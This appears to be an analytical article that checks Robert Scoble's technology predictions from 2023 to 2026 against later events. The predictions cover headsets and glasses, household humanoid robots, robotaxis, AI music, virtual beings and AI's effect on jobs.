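| People wear augmented reality glasses and talk to the computer | March 2023 | March 2028 | Not yet due. |
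| Truck-driving jobs disappear | March 2023 | 2028 to 2038 | Not yet due. |
| A humanoid delivers a pizza and offers to do the dishes | August 2023 | 2025 or 2026 | Wrong, barring a surprise in the last weeks of 2026. |
| Siri runs on a large language model | September 2023 | About September 2025 | Wrong. |
| AI is "pretty damn good at writing code" | September 2023 | September 2025 to September 2026 | Right. |
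| AI music "might be in the top 10" | September 2023 | September 2027 | Not yet due. |
| Glasses with a color display, camera and AI | February 2025 | 2026 | Right, and early. Meta's went on sale in September 2025. |
| Tesla and Waymo "take over" | May 2025 | 2026 | Too vague to score. Both grew quickly. |
| Machine shops are completely automatic | May 2025 | End of 2026 | Wrong. |
| AI gets rid of middle managers | May 2025 | No date | Impossible to score. |
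| Robotaxis significantly disrupt Uber | May 2025 | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due. |
| It is obvious to everybody that robotaxis are a better way to get around | February 2026 | End of 2026 | Wrong as worded. |
| Viewers can click on a shirt in a video and buy it | February 2026 | End of 2026 | Too vague. He said only that people would start to see this. |
| A virtual being sits beside you and talks | February 2026 | August 2027 | Not yet due. |
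| Robots and self-driving cars are everywhere | February 2026 | February 2029 | Not yet due. |
| Most of a show's audience watches in 3D | February 2026 | 2031 to 2036 | Not yet due. |
| Self-driving cars reach almost all of America, and people have glasses and humanoids at home | July 2026 | 2030 | Not yet due. |

### Apple's headset, Siri and 3D worlds

Scoble's most accurate forecasts were about a headset that Apple had nearly finished. In March 2023 he said that it was coming in June and that people would control it with their eyes, hands and voice. He was right, although news outlets had been reporting on the device for months. He had also expected it to be released by Christmas, but Apple set the release for early 2024. By August he expected it in April 2024, and Apple released it two months earlier than that.

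He was much further off about the software. Over dinner around 2014, a man who ran Siri had told him that Google's assistant was learning faster and that Apple would have to rebuild its own from scratch. Scoble expected Apple to announce the rebuilt Siri in June 2023, along with a home network that would let a headset or phone use the idle AI hardware in a Mac. Apple announced neither. The most noticeable change to Siri that June was that people no longer had to say "Hey" first. Scoble had suggested this too, but because he thought Siri would know where the user was looking. His dinner companion was right that Siri needed rebuilding, but could not have known so far ahead when Apple would manage it.

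Scoble's forecast about 3D worlds is a better example of getting the direction right and the date wrong. He imagined saying "take me to the Taj Mahal" and appearing in front of it, then asking for a purple tree and getting one where he pointed. He expected this by Christmas 2023 from Unity, which makes software for building games, or from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In August 2025, about 20 months after that date, Google showed Genie 3, which turns a written description into a world that the user can explore and change by typing. That November, World Labs, co-founded by Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, released its own tool for building worlds, which people can view in a headset.

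Scoble's second forecast was much better. Five months after the first, he agreed with the host of the show *Some Future Day* that much of this would arrive by Christmas 2024, and "certainly by Christmas 25." This forecast was vaguer and also covered new devices, but the later date was about right for the 3D worlds.

The machine shop forecast is harder to defend. He said "completely," and people still run machine shops. In July 2025 he talked about Chinese "dark factories," which build cars with nobody inside. Those show how far automation can go, but a car factory makes the same thing repeatedly, while a small machine shop may cut a few dozen of one part in the morning and a different part in the afternoon.

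### Household robots

Scoble's date for a household robot has moved in both directions. His date for glasses has mostly moved later.

| When he spoke | A humanoid that does housework | Glasses in general use |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About March 2027 | March 2028 |
| August 2023 | 2025 or 2026 | 2028 for a good lightweight pair, 2033 for most people |
| September 2023 | No date | September 2028 |
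| May 2025 | No date | May 2030 |
| June and July 2025 | 2032 to 2035 | 2028 to 2030 |
| February 2026 | 2030 or 2031 | Early 2028 for himself and his interviewer |
| July 2026 | 2030, but unclear for his own home | 2030 |

He originally argued that a robot able to buy groceries and bring them to his front door would also be able to put them away, do the dishes and fold the laundry. That doesn't necessarily follow. A robot can deliver groceries in a rigid box without handling anything soft, so it might be very good at deliveries and still be unable to fold laundry.

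He also said that Stanford had a robot that could already do thousands of tasks. When he repeated the claim in August, he put the number at 1,600. He may have been thinking of BEHAVIOR-1K, a Stanford project that lists 1,000 household activities for testing robots. Those tests run mostly in simulation, and an activity's inclusion on the list doesn't mean a robot can do it.

In August 2023 he brought the date forward by a year because Tesla had shown driving software that learned from video. This was a large change to base on one demonstration, especially one of a car, since a household robot has to handle objects rather than just avoid them.

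By June 2025 he was much more cautious. AI Biz Hour reports him saying that home robots "might be 7-10 years away" and that Tesla's Optimus could do only simple jobs such as emptying trash cans. He thought the makers lacked data, and said several companies were giving away camera glasses so people could record themselves cooking and doing laundry. A few weeks later he told The Agentic Insider that even the Chinese companies building these robots expected a truly general one to take about seven years.

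In February 2026 he again forecast four or five years and described nearly the same scene as in 2023, in which the robot hops out of a truck, rings the bell, talks its way in and does whatever he asks. He didn't say what had solved the data problem. He cited Elon Musk's plans to build about a million robots a year in California and ten million in Texas, starting in about two years, but allowed that it might take four because Musk is "a little advanced on dates." Production on that scale would not show that the robots could do household jobs such as cleaning a bathroom.

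Other people in robotics were less sure. Corso (2026), in *Beyond the CES hype*, wrote that that year's January consumer electronics show would offer thrilling demonstrations and "big promises we've been hearing since the 1960s." Jan Liphardt, who runs the robotics company OpenMind, told Koetsier, in *Robots won’t do chores, with OpenMind CEO Jan Liphardt*, that robot hands had only just begun to last thousands of hours between failures, up from dozens. He said nobody had worked out how a robot should wash its hands, which matters a great deal in a hospital. He also gave an economic explanation, saying that somebody would already have automated sock folding if people paid $1,000 an hour for it.

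Scoble has a better case on price. In 2023 he said a humanoid robot cost about $100,000, and that the revolution would come when mass production brought the price below $5,000. According to InvestorPlace's *Tech Predictions 2026*, 1X was charging $20,000 for early access to its NEO home robot and promising US deliveries in 2026. The article predicted small numbers of robots, supervised by people, and described the likely buyers as rich early adopters. That is some progress toward his forecast, but the price was still four times his $5,000 threshold.

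### Glasses

Scoble has put glasses about five years away almost every time he has forecast them. He said five years in March 2023, September 2023 and May 2025, and "probably five years away" in July 2025, though he added that it might be four. In a little over two years, the predicted date became about two years later.

He was more accurate when a specific product was close to release. In February 2025 he told Double Tap that the next year would bring glasses with color displays, cameras, microphones and AI. By July he expected Meta's in October, and they went on sale on September 30. Their small display, in one lens, shows messages and directions, which is useful but much more limited than the wraparound 40-foot screen he had described in 2023.

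He had also backed the wrong company, at least for the first few years. On Behind The Bots he argued that Mark Zuckerberg was at a disadvantage to Apple, which could use the iPhone to do the computing. Meta makes no phone, so its glasses would have to send AI work to distant data centers, causing delays and privacy problems. The technical argument was sensible, but buyers cared more about price and looks. By February 2025 Meta had sold more than a million pairs of Ray-Ban glasses that had a camera and speakers but no display. Scoble called them the AI wearable that had "really stuck with everyday people," and noted that they cost a few hundred dollars while the Vision Pro cost $3,500.

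A year later he still expected Apple to win, with glasses due in late 2027. He also gave good reasons why they were taking so long: the optics are hard, a hot computer hurts the wearer's face, and batteries are a big problem. He said engineers had been working on this for 15 years.

### His post about 2030

In March 2023, Nathan Labenz asked Scoble to describe daily life as far out as 2030, and Scoble began by talking about the unused part of his iMac's processor. He answered more directly in a post on X on July 4, 2026, predicting that in 2030 self-driving cars would reach almost all of America and people would have glasses and humanoid robots at home. It is unclear from the post when he expects to own a humanoid himself, so that part will be hard to check.

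The forecast about cars is ambitious but not absurd. Waymo and Tesla already carry riders in several cities, and about four in five Americans live in urban areas, so the companies could reach most people without covering most of the country's land. But "almost all" would also include small towns, where a car may sit idle for much of the day, and places with months of snow.

Self-driving cars can also reach an area without replacing the cars already there. In February 2026 an interviewer pointed out that the world has about 2 billion cars and makes 100 million a year, so replacing them all would take 20 years. Scoble replied that people would share. If a car spends the day driving the neighbors around, he said, the world needs 10 million cars rather than 100 million. He planned to buy a Tesla Cybercab and hoped never to see it at home. Sharing would help, but a tenfold reduction is hard to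 believe because so many people want to travel at eight in the morning. Scoble thought every car would have the technology in five to ten years.

He had also said in February that by the end of 2026 it would be obvious to everybody that robotaxis were a better way to get around. He based this partly on interviews with Waymo customers, who told him they would never drive again, but these were people who had chosen to take a Waymo and liked it. On November 15, *5 emerging technologies that may soon become part of everyday life* (James, 2026) still listed driverless rides among things that would soon be normal.

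### Agents, music and media

James's list also includes AI agents, which Scoble expects to answer people's email and phone calls, do their research and manage their calendars. He told The Agentic Insider that most consumers would see the power of agents only when they got glasses, because ordinary people work things out after a big change in how they use computers. He was right that the public would be slower than San Francisco to see it. It is less clear why they would need glasses, since an agent can answer email from a phone.

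Scoble based his music forecast on how fast the technology was improving, as he had with his Tesla. The founder of a music company had told him that songs made entirely by AI tested badly because listeners found them cold, and Scoble doubted that one could win *American Idol*. But he recalled that AI music had been terrible four years earlier and now had a good beat, so he thought it might reach the top 10 in another four years. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk," by the AI act Breaking Rust, led Billboard's chart of country song downloads. That is a start, but it is well short of a top 10 hit on the main chart, because so few people still buy downloads that a few thousand sales can be enough to lead the country downloads chart.

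Scoble imagines getting the news from a virtual Donald Trump, who sits on the couch beside you and explains what is happening in the White House while the AI looks up the latest reports. In February 2026 he said something like this was 18 months away. He had also said 18 months in July 2025, when he predicted millions of different virtual beings, so his forecast date moved from about January 2027 to about August 2027.

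The same thing happened with his forecast for a hat that reads brain signals. In July 2025 its makers promised it within two years for about $500. Scoble sensibly doubled both figures, reasoning that people always underestimate how long these products take. By February 2026 he had dropped that correction and was again saying two years.

### Jobs

On Some Future Day, Scoble said that AI was coming after everybody's job, even nursing, and that anyone who drove for a living would be out of work in 20 years. A few months earlier he had said truck drivers' jobs would go in "15 years, 5 years." That range is too wide to help a driver decide whether to retrain, even if he is right about the direction. In May 2025 he added middle managers to the list.

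By February 2026, Scoble worried about graduates looking for a first job in software, but he thought experienced people would do well because they know what a customer wants and can spot a bad answer. He expected many of those who lost corporate jobs to start small companies. He described a dentist in Mill Valley, California, who had automated the phones, billing and scheduling. The staff were afraid of losing their jobs, but Scoble said that mostly didn't happen, and that sales and morale went up.

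The evidence from 2026 fits this later view better than the claim about everybody's job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Interest rates were also rising in late 2022, which makes it harder to tell how much of the drop in hiring AI caused.

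Scoble also commented on the layoffs at Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, in February 2026. Layoffs at a single company are a poor test of his forecasts, because an executive who hired too many people would rather attribute the cuts to AI than admit the mistake. National employment figures are harder to misrepresent, though they take longer to come out.

Scoble said every business would have to automate like the dentist's office or be at a huge disadvantage. Most workers do not yet work that way. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup reported that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.
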